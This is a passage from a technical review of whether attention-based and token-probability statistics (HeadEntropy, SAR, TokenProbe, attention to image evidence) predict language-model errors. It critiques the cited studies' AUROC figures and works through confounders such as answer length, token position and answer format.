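On Llama-3.1-8B, HeadEntropy is barely better than chance, and the other two attention statistics do no better. Only token entropy, which doesn't use attention, predicts correctness on this model. Since 14 of the 24 pairs involve a Qwen3 model, the overall average mostly reflects that family. If Qwen3, Gemma and Llama are weighted equally, HeadEntropy averages 0.69 and token entropy 0.67, so most of HeadEntropy's lead disappears.

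Llama is also the only one of the five models that answers without first writing out its reasoning. Ostmeier and colleagues note that the signal is strongest on the "thinking" models but do not establish why. One model without reasoning is not enough to separate the effect of reasoning from that of model family. Gemma, which also reasons first, scores lower than the three Qwen3 models.

Unfinished reasoning may be part of the explanation. The researchers capped responses at 768 tokens and removed truncated responses only from the probes' training data. On MedMCQA, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B all averaged more than 500 tokens of reasoning, so some of their responses probably hit the limit. A response cut off before it reaches an answer counts as wrong, so a statistic that varies with length could predict these errors even if it had no connection to grounding. Recomputing the AUROC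 on complete responses would show how much truncation matters.

### Choosing heads

A plain mean over heads can also fail because diffuse attention may accompany errors in some of Llama's heads and correct answers in others, and the two effects would cancel out. One could instead look for individual heads that predict correctness, but Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, enough for the chance effect described in the previous section to be large.

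Suppose a researcher computes an AUROC for each head on the same $n$ questions, half of them answered correctly. If a head has no predictive value, its AUROC varies around 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{3n}$, or 0.04 for 200 questions. Among 1,024 independent heads of this kind, the AUROC farthest from 0.5 in either direction is typically 3.4 standard deviations away. The table shows the AUROC that this most extreme head would reach, and the corresponding value for the most extreme of the 32 heads in one layer.

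| Questions | Best of 32 useless heads | Best of 1,024 useless heads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

With 200 questions, the best useless head thus appears slightly better than HeadEntropy really is on FEVER.

Choosing the head with the highest measured AUROC can also miss a head that does predict correctness. If one of the 1,024 heads had a true AUROC of 0.60, its measured AUROC on 200 questions would usually fall between 0.56 and 0.64. In roughly four out of five such samples, some head with no predictive value would score higher.

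Testing the chosen head on held-out questions prevents the inflation, because a useless head has an expected AUROC of 0.5 there. Before looking at these questions, the researcher also has to decide whether higher scores predict correct or incorrect answers. If a dataset contains several responses to the same question, they all have to go into the same set, or some held-out questions will also have been used to choose the head.

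In cross-validation, each part of the data serves as the test set once, and the researcher selects the head again each time using only the remaining parts. This makes better use of small datasets. Selecting the head on all the data before cross-validating would bring the inflation back.

### Probes and new kinds of question

Instead of choosing one head, a probe can give each head its own coefficient. Ostmeier and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the heads' traces:

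$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\left(b + \sum_k \beta_k h_k\right)$$

Here $h_k$ is the average trace of head $k$, $\beta_k$ is its coefficient, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The fitting procedure penalises large coefficients, which sets many to zero. The researchers trained a separate probe for each model on 30,000 graded examples from TriviaQA, HotpotQA or MedMCQA and tested it on other questions from the same dataset.

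These probes reached an average AUROC of 0.867. On Llama-3.1-8B, where the plain mean was nearly useless, they reached 0.879 on TriviaQA, 0.858 on HotpotQA and 0.739 on MedMCQA. Llama's attention therefore contains information about correctness that averaging over its heads mostly loses. The middle layers contributed most. Performance levelled off with about a fifth of the training data, and more complex classifiers did little better than logistic regression.

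These figures are accurate enough only for broad comparisons. Ostmeier and colleagues report 0.88 for the TriviaQA probe on Llama in their main comparison, but 0.93 and 0.94 in two supplementary tests of what appears to be the same probe. That difference is larger than the differences between many rival methods.

Moving a probe to a different dataset removes most of its advantage. The researchers also fitted probes to the final-layer states, the lookback ratios and the ICR scores:

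| Input to the probe | Same dataset | Another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| HeadEntropy | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Final-layer state | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| ICR scores | 0.77 | 0.49 |

On a different kind of question, the HeadEntropy probe was only 0.001 better than the plain mean, which needs no graded answers. The probe had learned from its 30,000 graded examples which heads matter for one kind of question. That may be enough for a company that keeps checking answers to similar questions, but the company would have to grade new examples whenever the questions changed.

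The main text of the paper describes HeadEntropy's plain mean as performing as well as a transferred probe on hidden states (the model's internal vectors). But the appendix lists an AUROC of 0.62 for that probe, which would put the plain mean well ahead.

Ostmeier and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on nearly deterministic answers work on answers sampled more randomly. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the AUROC changed by at most 0.05. On MedMCQA, it fell from 0.74 to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.94 to 0.70 for Qwen3-8B. The models' accuracy on MedMCQA also fell, to 18% and 12%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers attribute the drop in AUROC to the unreliable answers rather than the signal, but users most need a warning when a model's answers become unreliable.

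### Attention patterns in code

A spread statistic reduces each head's attention to one number and discards its shape. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* keeps more of the shape by treating each head's attention weights as an image. A neural network learned to reconstruct hidden parts of these images, and a clustering program then sorted each head's images into recurring patterns, such as diagonal bands or vertical stripes. For each prediction, a classifier received every head's pattern and classified the prediction as correct or incorrect.

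The researchers applied this to three StarCoder2 models, which have 720 to 1,920 heads, on tasks where the model fills in missing Java code. Each task had 10,000 examples, half of them correct, and they used ten-fold cross-validation. The accuracies given earlier, from 55% to just over 70%, correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.57 to 0.77 if we again assume normal distributions. These are well below the AUROCs of HeadEntropy's probes on the HeadEntropy datasets.

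The comparison is loose because the models, tasks and classifiers all differ. Reducing an image to one of a few patterns also discards detail, and the network that encodes the images was trained only on correct predictions. But one advantage of the study over HeadEntropy's tests is that every input was 256 tokens long, so the classifier couldn't rely on input length.

The classifier's success was unrelated to the code model's performance on the task. A few heads accounted for most of the classifier's success on each task, but they differed between tasks. HeadEntropy's probes may lose accuracy on new datasets because the important heads differ there too.

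### Weighting the probability of each token

Token importance can also enter a score through a different route. Each time a model writes a token, it assigns that token a probability, and the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is a standard measure of uncertainty:

$$U = -\sum_i \ln p_i$$

Every token counts equally in this sum, including those that add little to the meaning. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "density of an object" when asked for the ratio of mass to volume. Only "density" determines whether the answer is right, but the model may be most uncertain about "of".

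Their method, SAR, removes each token in turn and uses a separate language model to measure how far the meaning of the text changes. Despite the name, it does not use attention weights. Dividing each token's relevance by the total gives weights $r_i$ that add up to one, and the token-weighted score is

$$U_{\text{weighted}} = -\sum_i r_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose each of the four words is a single token, with relevance weights of 0.70 for "density", 0.10 for "of", and 0.05 and 0.15 for the other two. If their probabilities are 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, in the same order, the weighted sum of their negative log probabilities is 0.26. Swapping the probabilities of "density" and "of" raises this score to 1.16, but the unweighted sum is 2.04 in both cases. MARS (Meaning-Aware Response Scoring), a related method, also gives more weight to the tokens that contribute most to an answer's meaning.

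The weighting improved predictions very little. Duan and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models from 2023, with 13 or 33 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. They sampled five answers per question and used the uncertainty of these samples to predict whether the model's most likely answer was correct. The average AUROC was 0.675 for the plain sum and 0.678 for the token-weighted score. Across the eight pairs of model and dataset, weighting changed the AUROC by between −0.002 and +0.010.

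The weighted score barely exceeds the plain sum, the simplest score, but it improves more on the plain average per token, which reached 0.644. The average is the closer comparison because the relevance weights also turn the sum into an average. Weighting seems to recover the predictive performance lost by averaging.

SAR has a second component, which treats an answer as more certain if the other sampled answers resemble it. This component scored 0.727 alone and 0.724 when combined with token weighting. In these tests, nearly all of SAR's improvement came from comparing answers with one another. Combining the components helped in at least one other test. On conversational questions with OPT-30b, an older model, each component scored 0.723 alone and the two together scored 0.748.

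Duan and colleagues motivate the weighting by observing that tokens of low relevance account for most of the total uncertainty in OPT-13b's answers. They summed uncertainty over tokens, and most tokens have low relevance, so the result partly reflects how many such tokens there are. It doesn't show that the model is more uncertain about a typical "of" than about a typical noun.

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, use token probabilities without a separate measure of relevance. Their statistic, TokenProbe, is the share of tokens in a response whose log-probability $\ell_t$ is above the average $\bar\ell$ for that response:

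$$\text{TokenProbe} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\ell_t > \bar\ell]$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and as 0 if it doesn't. A response with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a TokenProbe of 0.80, because four tokens are above the average. So does a response with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, although the model was less confident about every token. TokenProbe therefore measures whether a model's uncertainty comes from a few very improbable tokens or from many moderately improbable ones.

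On 1,288 mathematics problems from four benchmarks, TokenProbe's correlation with correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.37 across five models. These correlations correspond to AUROCs of about 0.61 to 0.71 if half the answers are right. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 61.5% in the quarter of responses with the lowest TokenProbe values to 92.9% in the quarter with the highest.

These correlations combine problems from benchmarks of very different difficulty. In another run, Qwen3-4B answered 90% of the MATH problems correctly but only 40% of those from AIME, a harder competition, and its average TokenProbe was slightly higher on MATH. The correlations may therefore partly reflect which benchmark a problem came from.

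Zeng and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B's different responses to the same problem, controlling for length, average confidence and repetition. The relation remained positive on both benchmarks, with coefficients of 0.277 on MATH and 0.148 on OlympiadBench. They give no confidence intervals, but comparing responses to the same problem is a much better test than the pooled correlation.

Further training can reverse the relation. Zeng and colleagues trained four models on reasoning texts that a filter had shortened by deleting passages with low token probabilities. The filter also deleted more than 90% of phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me re-check", which models use to begin correcting themselves. In the trained models, the correlation between TokenProbe and correctness was between −0.40 and −0.53, because many wrong responses ended in repetition, and a model assigns high probabilities to text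 that it is repeating. One of these models, when asked about the divisors of 284, alternated between two statements until it reached the 8,192-token limit, and every token in the second half of its response had an above-average probability.

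## Does attention to the right tokens predict a correct answer?

Location statistics, which measure attention to the evidence itself, do not clearly predict errors much better than spread statistics. In the few direct tests, a location statistic typically ranks a right answer above a wrong one 70–75% of the time on tasks where it works, and on some tasks it does no better than chance. HeadEntropy, a spread statistic, reaches a similar average on other models and questions without anyone specifying which tokens matter.

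### How researchers mark the evidence

In reading-comprehension datasets such as HotpotQA, annotators mark the sentences that support the answer. In needle-in-a-haystack tests, researchers place the evidence in the text, so they know where it is. However, several of the direct comparisons between right and wrong answers use questions about images. A vision-language model divides an image into patches and turns each one into a token, so researchers can measure attention to part of an image as they would for a word. Annotators draw a box around the relevant region, such as the total on a receipt, and every patch that overlaps the box counts as evidence. For multiple-choice puzzles, researchers can use the region that shows the correct option instead.

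A large box receives more attention than a small one even if the model attends evenly to the whole image. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, correct for this by comparing the average weight per token in a region with the average over the whole input. If $E$ is the set of evidence tokens and the $n$ input tokens share a total weight of one, then

$$\text{relative attention}(E) = \frac{n}{|E|}\sum_{i\in E} w_i$$

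If 20 of 400 tokens contain the evidence and together receive 15% of the weight, their relative attention is 3. A value of 1 means the model attends to the evidence no more than to an average token.

Researchers compare these values between right and wrong answers, as they do for spread statistics. But they can use a location statistic to detect errors in new answers only if a program can identify the relevant tokens without the answer key. Otherwise the statistic can only help explain errors.

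### The correct option in visual puzzles

The Mind's Eye benchmark contains eight kinds of visual puzzle, including paper folding and mental rotation. Sinha and colleagues took 25 puzzles of each kind and measured the share of the model's image attention that fell on the correct option while the model wrote out its reasoning. They averaged attention over the heads of the final layer. Across the 200 puzzles, this share correlated with correctness at 0.34, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70.

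Some background patches attract attention regardless of the question, much like attention sinks in text. The correlation rose to 0.41, or an AUROC of about 0.74, after a normalisation meant to remove their influence. The 95% confidence interval for the original correlation is about 0.21 to 0.46, which includes 0.41, so the underlying relation may be similar with and without the normalisation.

When the model answered correctly, the correct option received 24% of the attention and the average wrong option 16%. When it answered wrongly, the option it chose received 18% and the correct one 17%. The correct option therefore received only one percentage point more attention in wrong answers than the average wrong option did in correct answers, so the model seems not to have singled it out. This doesn't fit Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that models find the relevant region but reason about it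 badly.

Attention to the option the model chose might also predict correctness, and measuring it doesn't require the answer key. In the same averages, that option received 24% of the attention when the answer was right and 18% when it was wrong. If both distributions are normal with the reported standard deviations, the AUROC would be about 0.72. This prediction would be easy to test directly, since a program can identify which option the model chose.

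However, some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Sinha and colleagues report an accuracy of only 35.7% in the quarter of items with the most attention to the correct option, and take this as a sign that attention is not enough. But the model answered 87 of the 200 items correctly (43.5%), so this quarter would be below average, when a correlation of 0.34 means it should be around 66%. A quarter of the items is 50, and no whole number of correct answers out of 50 gives 35.7%. The overall accuracy is also surprisingly high, because the best model in the main results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averages only 33% over the eight kinds of puzzle.

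The correlation also pools two kinds of puzzle that have six options with others that have four. With six options, a guess is less likely to be right and each option tends to receive less attention. This alone would produce some positive correlation, even if attention predicted nothing within any one kind of puzzle. The result is therefore only tentative evidence that attention to the correct option predicts success.

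### Returning to a restated question

Models trained to reason often begin by restating the question. Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes as Anchors*, call this restatement an echo and propose that it helps the model keep track of the problem while it calculates. They tested the idea on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which solved 819 of 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark.

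The researchers used a small classifier to estimate where the opening echo ended, then measured the average attention from tokens in the written reasoning to the echo. In layers 7–18, the echo received 14.5% of the attention in right answers and 11.6% in wrong ones (AUROC 0.72). Attention to the original question differed less, at 12.2% and 11.5% (AUROC 0.59). In one correct solution, about a woman who sells duck eggs, attention to the echo concentrated on the quantities and on words such as "eggs". A program can compute the whole statistic without human labels, so it could in principle flag doubtful answers to new questions.

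Restating the question may not explain the difference. The classifier found no echo of the question in 334 responses, and among these the model also attended more to the opening of correct responses than of incorrect ones. The table gives the share of last-layer attention that went to the opening.

| Response | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an echo | 13.7% | 10.5% | 3.3 points |
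| Without an echo | 13.3% | 9.9% | 3.4 points |

The difference between right and wrong answers is nearly the same in both rows. If the echo explained why attention to the opening predicts success, the difference should be much smaller without an echo.

Response length could also explain why right answers attend more to the opening. The average covers every token of the reasoning, including those in the opening, and the first tokens have little other generated text to attend to. If a head spread its attention evenly over the text generated so far, an opening of 220 tokens would receive an average of 85% of that attention in a response of 440 tokens, but only 60% in one of 880. If the model writes more when it struggles, wrong answers will show less attention to the opening for this reason alone. Hao and colleagues repeated the measurement with openings of 32, 64 and 128 tokens, and right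 answers still attended more to them, by 1.1 to 2.8 percentage points. These tests did not control for response length, though.

Comparing answers at the same token position avoids this problem. Right answers attended significantly more to the opening at 10 of the first 32 positions of the response. Wrong answers attended significantly more to the original question at 22 of those positions, although they attended to it slightly less over the whole response. The direction of the difference can therefore depend on which part of the response researchers measure.

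### Finding the evidence and using it

A model can answer incorrectly because it never attends to the evidence, or because it attends to the evidence but misreads it, doesn't use it or reasons badly from it. Only the first kind of failure should show up clearly in a statistic that measures where the model attends.

Liu and colleagues found many signs of the second kind. They measured relative attention in every layer on VisualCOT, a collection of questions about images in which people drew boxes around the evidence. In models from several families, the deeper layers attended much more to the evidence than to the rest of the image, whether the answer was right or wrong. Some wrong answers were that the image didn't contain the information, even though the model was attending to the correct spot. In another wrong answer, the model connected the brand name Logitech with a "nano receiver", probably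 because the two often appear together in its training data.

Attention located the evidence fairly well. For six models from the LLaVA, Qwen and Gemma families, Liu and colleagues averaged attention over the layers that best located the evidence in a small sample, then smoothed the map. On four datasets of documents, receipts and photographs containing text, an evidence patch scored higher than a patch without evidence 79–85% of the time. This is also an AUROC, but it measures how well attention finds the evidence rather than how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Attention can favour the evidence in both right and wrong answers and still be stronger in the right ones.

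Suppose a statistic recorded perfectly whether the model had found the evidence, and nothing else. Let $m$ be the share of wrong answers in which the model found it, and $g$ the share of right answers in which it didn't. If ties count as half, the statistic's AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = 1-\frac{m+g}{2}$$

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the model finds the evidence for 80 and answers 60 of those correctly. It misses the evidence for the other 20 and gets 4 of them right by guessing. Of the 36 wrong answers, 20 came after the model had found the evidence, so $m$ is 0.56. Of the 64 right answers, 4 came when it had not, so $g$ is 0.06. The AUROC is 0.69, even though the statistic measures without error whether the model found the evidence. If the model had used the evidence correctly all 80 times, $m$ would be zero and the AUROC would be 0.98.

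Even if a model never guesses correctly without finding the evidence, such a statistic can score at most 0.75 when the model also finds the evidence in half of its wrong answers. If the model always finds the evidence, the statistic can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, no matter how many mistakes the model makes. A statistic based on real attention weights could exceed the limit if the weights also reflected how well the model uses the evidence, for example because it attends more strongly to text that it can easily interpret. But noise in the weights would usually keep a statistic below the limit.

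Liu and colleagues also tested whether models answer better when the evidence stands out more. They used the attention map to darken the parts of the image that received little attention, then asked the question again. This method, VEA, needs no human-drawn boxes at this stage. Across eight models, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points.

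Four of these models used attention maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B because extracting their own took too much memory. The other four, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself, used their own maps and gained 5.5 points on average, equivalent to about a sixth of their errors. This suggests that some errors occur even though the model's attention is already on the evidence.

VEA also changes the instructions so that the model must use only words from the picture, especially those in the highlighted region. This change alone could increase exact matches by making the model copy the wording more closely. In a separate test, asking models to focus on the relevant evidence, without changing the image, raised the score by only 0.1 points on average. That request didn't limit them to words from the picture, so the result doesn't rule out the copying explanation.

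A model can attend to the right patch and still be unable to read it. If the image encoder has blurred a 3 and an 8 until they look alike, neither attending to the digit nor darkening its surroundings will recover the difference. The label "seeing but not believing" therefore probably covers some cases in which the encoder never captured the detail clearly.

Hao and colleagues ran a comparable test on text. They took mathematics problems that a model had answered incorrectly, kept the first half of its reasoning, and had the model continue from there, either directly or after the phrase "now I need to look back at the question again:". The phrase raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 26% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 21% to 29% for Qwen3-8B. A version of Qwen3-8B without reasoning training scored 11% with or without the phrase.

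In these cases, the model had access to the question all along but didn't use it properly the first time. The comparison has no control phrase, such as "wait", so the benefit might come from any prompt to reconsider. The change in accuracy also doesn't show that attention to the question rose.

### Attention that fades during reasoning

A model that reasons at length can read the evidence early and write down what it needs. *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) tracked attention during this process in two Qwen3-VL models and GLM-4.6V-Flash. It used 300 questions from each of three benchmarks: MathVista (math problems about figures), HallusionBench (images altered to mislead the model), and MMMU-Pro (expert-level science questions). Two annotators drew boxes around all the image regions needed for each answer.

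Depending on the model and benchmark, attention to these boxes fell by 57–91% between the first reasoning token and the last answer token. About 80% of the completed answers were still correct.

Raghu and Pandev call this evidence collapse and argue that the models disengage from the evidence. But part of the drop is unavoidable, because a fixed total of attention is split between the image and a growing amount of text. The Qwen models attended less to the image overall, but a larger share of their image attention went to the evidence. On HallusionBench, Qwen3-VL-2B's total image attention fell from 0.125 to 0.044 and its attention to the evidence fell from 0.015 to 0.007, so the evidence's share of image attention rose from about 12% to 16%.

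To compare right and wrong answers, the researchers summed attention to the whole image, which doesn't require boxes, over five points in the reasoning. They report the differences in units of standard deviations. The table shows these differences converted to AUROCs, assuming normal distributions, alongside the measured AUROCs of token entropy.

| Benchmark | Model | Image attention | Token entropy |
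|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| HallusionBench | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| HallusionBench | GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| MMMU-Pro | Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| MMMU-Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| MMMU-Pro | GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| MathVista | Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| MathVista | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| MathVista | GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.50 | 0.73 |

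Image attention predicts correctness fairly well on HallusionBench, weakly on MMMU-Pro and hardly at all on MathVista. Token entropy does better in all nine cases. The differences between benchmarks may reflect how much their questions require a model to keep checking the image. In one HallusionBench example, the model compares two maps. It can answer the unaltered version correctly from general knowledge, but it has to keep checking the image to answer the altered one. GLM-4.6V-Flash got the altered version wrong with almost the same confidence as on the unaltered one (87% against 90%), while its attention to the image fell. In a geometry problem, a model can copy the lengths into an equation and then solve it without the figure.

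The near-chance results on MathVista also combine two opposite differences. At the start of the reasoning, wrong answers came with more attention to the image than right ones, by 0.34 to 0.41 standard deviations. Later they mostly came with less, and the two differences largely cancelled out in the total. A researcher who measured attention only at the first token would conclude that more attention to the image predicts a wrong answer. Perhaps harder figures require more attention at first and also lead to more mistakes.

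Raghu and Pandev tested whether image attention helps identify errors that token entropy misses. They fitted a probe on one benchmark and applied it to another, in 18 combinations of model, training benchmark and test benchmark. Adding image attention to token entropy raised the AUROC in 4 combinations and lowered it in the other 14. A probe gives attention a single coefficient, but attention's relation to correctness changes between benchmarks.

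### Right answers with little attention to the evidence

Sinha and colleagues describe attention to the correct option as necessary but not sufficient for a right answer. In the formula above, "not sufficient" means $m$ is greater than zero, and the evidence for this is good. "Necessary" means $g$ is zero. Testing that requires a count of the right answers that came with little attention to the evidence, which a positive correlation doesn't provide.

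Their statistics suggest that there are many such answers. Among the 87 right answers, the correct option received on average 8 percentage points more attention than the wrong options. The reported test statistic of 4.32 implies that this is only about 0.46 standard deviations of the difference. If the differences are normally distributed, the correct option received less attention than the average wrong one in about a third of the right answers. The estimate falls to about a fifth if we use the standard deviations given for the two shares and assume that the shares vary independently. On either estimate, $g$ is well above zero.

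Guessing alone would produce this pattern. If all 113 wrong answers were guesses among four options, about 38 other guesses would have been correct. A statistic that measures whether the model found the evidence cannot distinguish correct guesses from wrong ones. The problem is smaller for questions that require a written answer, because guesses there are rarely correct.

In *Echoes as Anchors*, the model didn't need to restate the question to answer correctly either. It solved 57% of the problems where the classifier detected no restatement, compared with 64% of those where it detected one. The 191 problems solved without a restatement made up 23% of all correct answers.

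Raghu and Pandev counted the answers that a model gave with low token entropy, and so apparently with confidence, but with little attention to the image relative to other answers over the whole of its reasoning. Averaged over repeated splits of the data, there were only about 31 such answers across all models and benchmarks. About 25 of them were right, including all 13 on MathVista. Among the confident answers with more image attention, about 95% were right. Low image attention therefore went with a higher error rate, but most of the answers were still correct, and the groups are too small for precise rates.

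Some of these answers probably came from knowledge the model already had. For others, a little attention to the image may have been enough, or the model may have used information from the image in layers or heads that the statistic left out. Hiding the evidence and asking again would show which answers depended on it.

Rejecting answers because the model paid little attention to the image can make a warning system worse. Raghu and Pandev built a system that accepted the 90% of answers with the lowest estimated risk, based on token entropy. They then rejected the 5% of accepted answers with the least image attention and replaced them with the next-best answers by token entropy. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the error rate among accepted answers fell by 1.9 percentage points on MMMU-Pro but rose by 1.9 points on MathVista. The change helped in 6 of the 18 combinations and hurt in 12, because the rejected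 answers were often right and some of their replacements were wrong.

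## Controlling for length, position, difficulty and format

A statistic can differ between right and wrong answers for reasons unrelated to how the model reached them. If hard questions tend to be long, and entropy rises with length, wrong answers will have higher entropy even if attention did not contribute to the errors. Length is then a confounder, meaning that it affects both the statistic and correctness.

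If the confounder is the only link between the two, their correlation is the product of its correlations with each. Suppose length correlates at 0.6 with entropy and at −0.5 with correctness. Entropy will then correlate at −0.30 with correctness, which is nearly as strong as many of the relations in the previous sections. The partial correlation removes this contribution:

$$r_{sy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{sy}-r_{sz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

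where $s$ is the statistic, $y$ is correctness and $z$ is the confounder. An observed correlation of −0.30 would become zero, and one of −0.40 would become −0.14.

### Length

A head that spreads its attention evenly has an entropy of 3.26 nats (ln 26) over a 26-token text and 7.13 nats over a 1,243-token text. The 3.87-nat difference comes entirely from length, and it exceeds the highest entropy possible for the shorter text.

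HeadEntropy's trace depends less on length because it can't exceed 1. But Ostmeier and colleagues average it over all the tokens in a section, and the early tokens have few others to attend to, which lowers the average more in short sections. If the question is the whole text, a head with perfectly even attention averages 0.85 over 26 tokens and 0.99 over 1,243.

Dividing entropy by ln n, as *Counting on Thinking* does separately for each head, gives even attention a value of 1 in any text. The correction works less well for a head that attends to a fixed number of tokens however long the text is:

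| Head | Entropy, 26 tokens | Entropy, 1,243 tokens | Normalised, 26 tokens | Normalised, 1,243 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all tokens | 3.26 | 7.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Even over five tokens | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.49 | 0.23 |

The second head does the same thing in both texts, but after normalisation it looks twice as concentrated in the longer one. Real models have heads of both kinds, so both versions of entropy depend on text length. Researchers therefore also need to include length as a separate variable or compare only texts of similar length.

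Answer length often predicts errors better than any attention statistic. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each question from two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models. On the MATH benchmark, correct answers averaged 2,460 tokens for one model and 2,907 for the other, while wrong answers averaged 6,106 and 6,521. The correlations between length and accuracy were −0.68 and −0.72 on MATH, and −0.53 and −0.16 on the easier GSM8K problems.

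Any statistic that rises or falls with answer length will partly reflect the relation between length and correctness. A simple check is to predict correctness from length alone, then test whether adding the statistic improves the prediction on held-out questions.

### Attention to a false claim

Length affects location statistics too, since a longer passage tends to receive a larger share of attention. Nguyen and Salim (2026) controlled for this in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, a study of how models handle other people's beliefs. Their prompts have the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", with the options "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable". The right answer is "Yes" whether or not X is true, but models often answer "No" when X is false.

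For 500 false claims, the researchers measured how much of the last prompt token's attention fell on the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. They then fitted a linear regression for each model:

$$\text{share}_i = a + b\,\text{wrong}_i + c\,\text{length}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$\text{wrong}_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $\text{length}_i$ is the claim's token count, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the share that the regression does not explain. The coefficient $b$ is the difference in attention between wrong and right answers for claims of equal length. The table gives shares in per cent and differences in percentage points.

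| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference | Difference at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 3.8 | 7.1 | 3.3 | 2.88 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 3.5 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 1.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 5.4 | 7.1 | 1.7 | 1.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 8.5 | 9.8 | 1.3 | 1.22 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
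| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.03 |

Attention to the claim was higher on wrongly answered questions in all ten models, though for Llama 3.2 3B the difference was about 1% of the share and not significant. In the other nine, the difference remained significant after the adjustment. Length accounted for about two fifths of the difference in Llama 3.3 70B and almost none of it in several others.

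The regression predicts attention from correctness, so it doesn't directly measure how well attention would detect errors, but the p-values give a lower limit on this. Llama 3.3 70B made only 23 errors, and with so few, a p-value below 0.0001 requires the average attention shares for correct and incorrect answers to differ by more than 0.8 standard deviations. That corresponds to an AUROC above 0.72 if the shares follow normal distributions with equal variance. For Qwen 3.5 4B, which made 341 errors, the same p-value implies only that the AUROC is above about 0.60.

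Attention to the relevant text accompanied right answers in most of the previous section's tests, but here it accompanies wrong ones because the truth of the claim is irrelevant to the question. Nguyen and Salim used another language model to classify the written reasoning. Responses that fact-checked a false claim were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for other responses. Telling the models not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over four verbs such as "believe" and "think".

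Even among claims of equal length, a model may attend more to a notorious falsehood and also be more likely to correct it. Comparing the same claim under different phrasings would hold its length, subject and familiarity constant. Nguyen and Salim's 18 phrasings would suit this comparison because they strongly affect accuracy. With "I vaguely remember", models did 50 percentage points better on true claims than on false ones, but with "I seriously doubt" they did 14 points worse on true claims.

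### Token position

Attention weights also depend on the position at which researchers read them. If attention is spread evenly, the first token gets 10% of the weight from the tenth token and 0.1% from the thousandth. Position can also be related to correctness, for example if a benchmark's harder questions have their evidence earlier in the text. Plotting both the statistic and accuracy against position would show this.

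Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Opening*, adjusted for position when they studied the first token of a model's written reasoning. They took existing reasoning texts from three models and swapped only the first token, for example "First" for "Okay". At each later position, they measured how much the swap changed the next-token probabilities and compared this change with the attention from that position to the first token.

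Within a response, the rank correlation between attention and sensitivity averaged 0.32 to 0.40, depending on the model, benchmark and opening word. Both quantities can vary with position, so some of this correlation could arise without any direct link between them. Removing the linear trend with position from each quantity left a correlation of 0.25 to 0.38.

A linear adjustment for position may not remove its whole effect, because even attention to the first token falls steeply at first and then levels off. Making comparisons within narrow bands of position would be a stricter test. The study also measures the change in the next token's probabilities, not whether the answer is correct. Its adjusted result shows that attention carries some information about influence beyond position, but not that attention predicts errors.

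### Answer format and chance

Correct guesses lower a statistic's AUROC more when questions have fewer answer options. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions and guesses the rest, and a statistic perfectly separates the two groups. On questions with written answers, where guesses almost never succeed, the statistic's AUROC is about 1. With four options it is 0.90, because a fifth of the right answers are guesses. With two options it is 0.83. A lower AUROC on a true-or-false benchmark therefore doesn't mean that attention is less informative on that benchmark.

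Answer format also changes the statistic. A one-letter answer gives a different average from a paragraph-long answer, and the number of options matters too, as in the visual puzzles of the previous section. Comparing answers within each format removes this effect.

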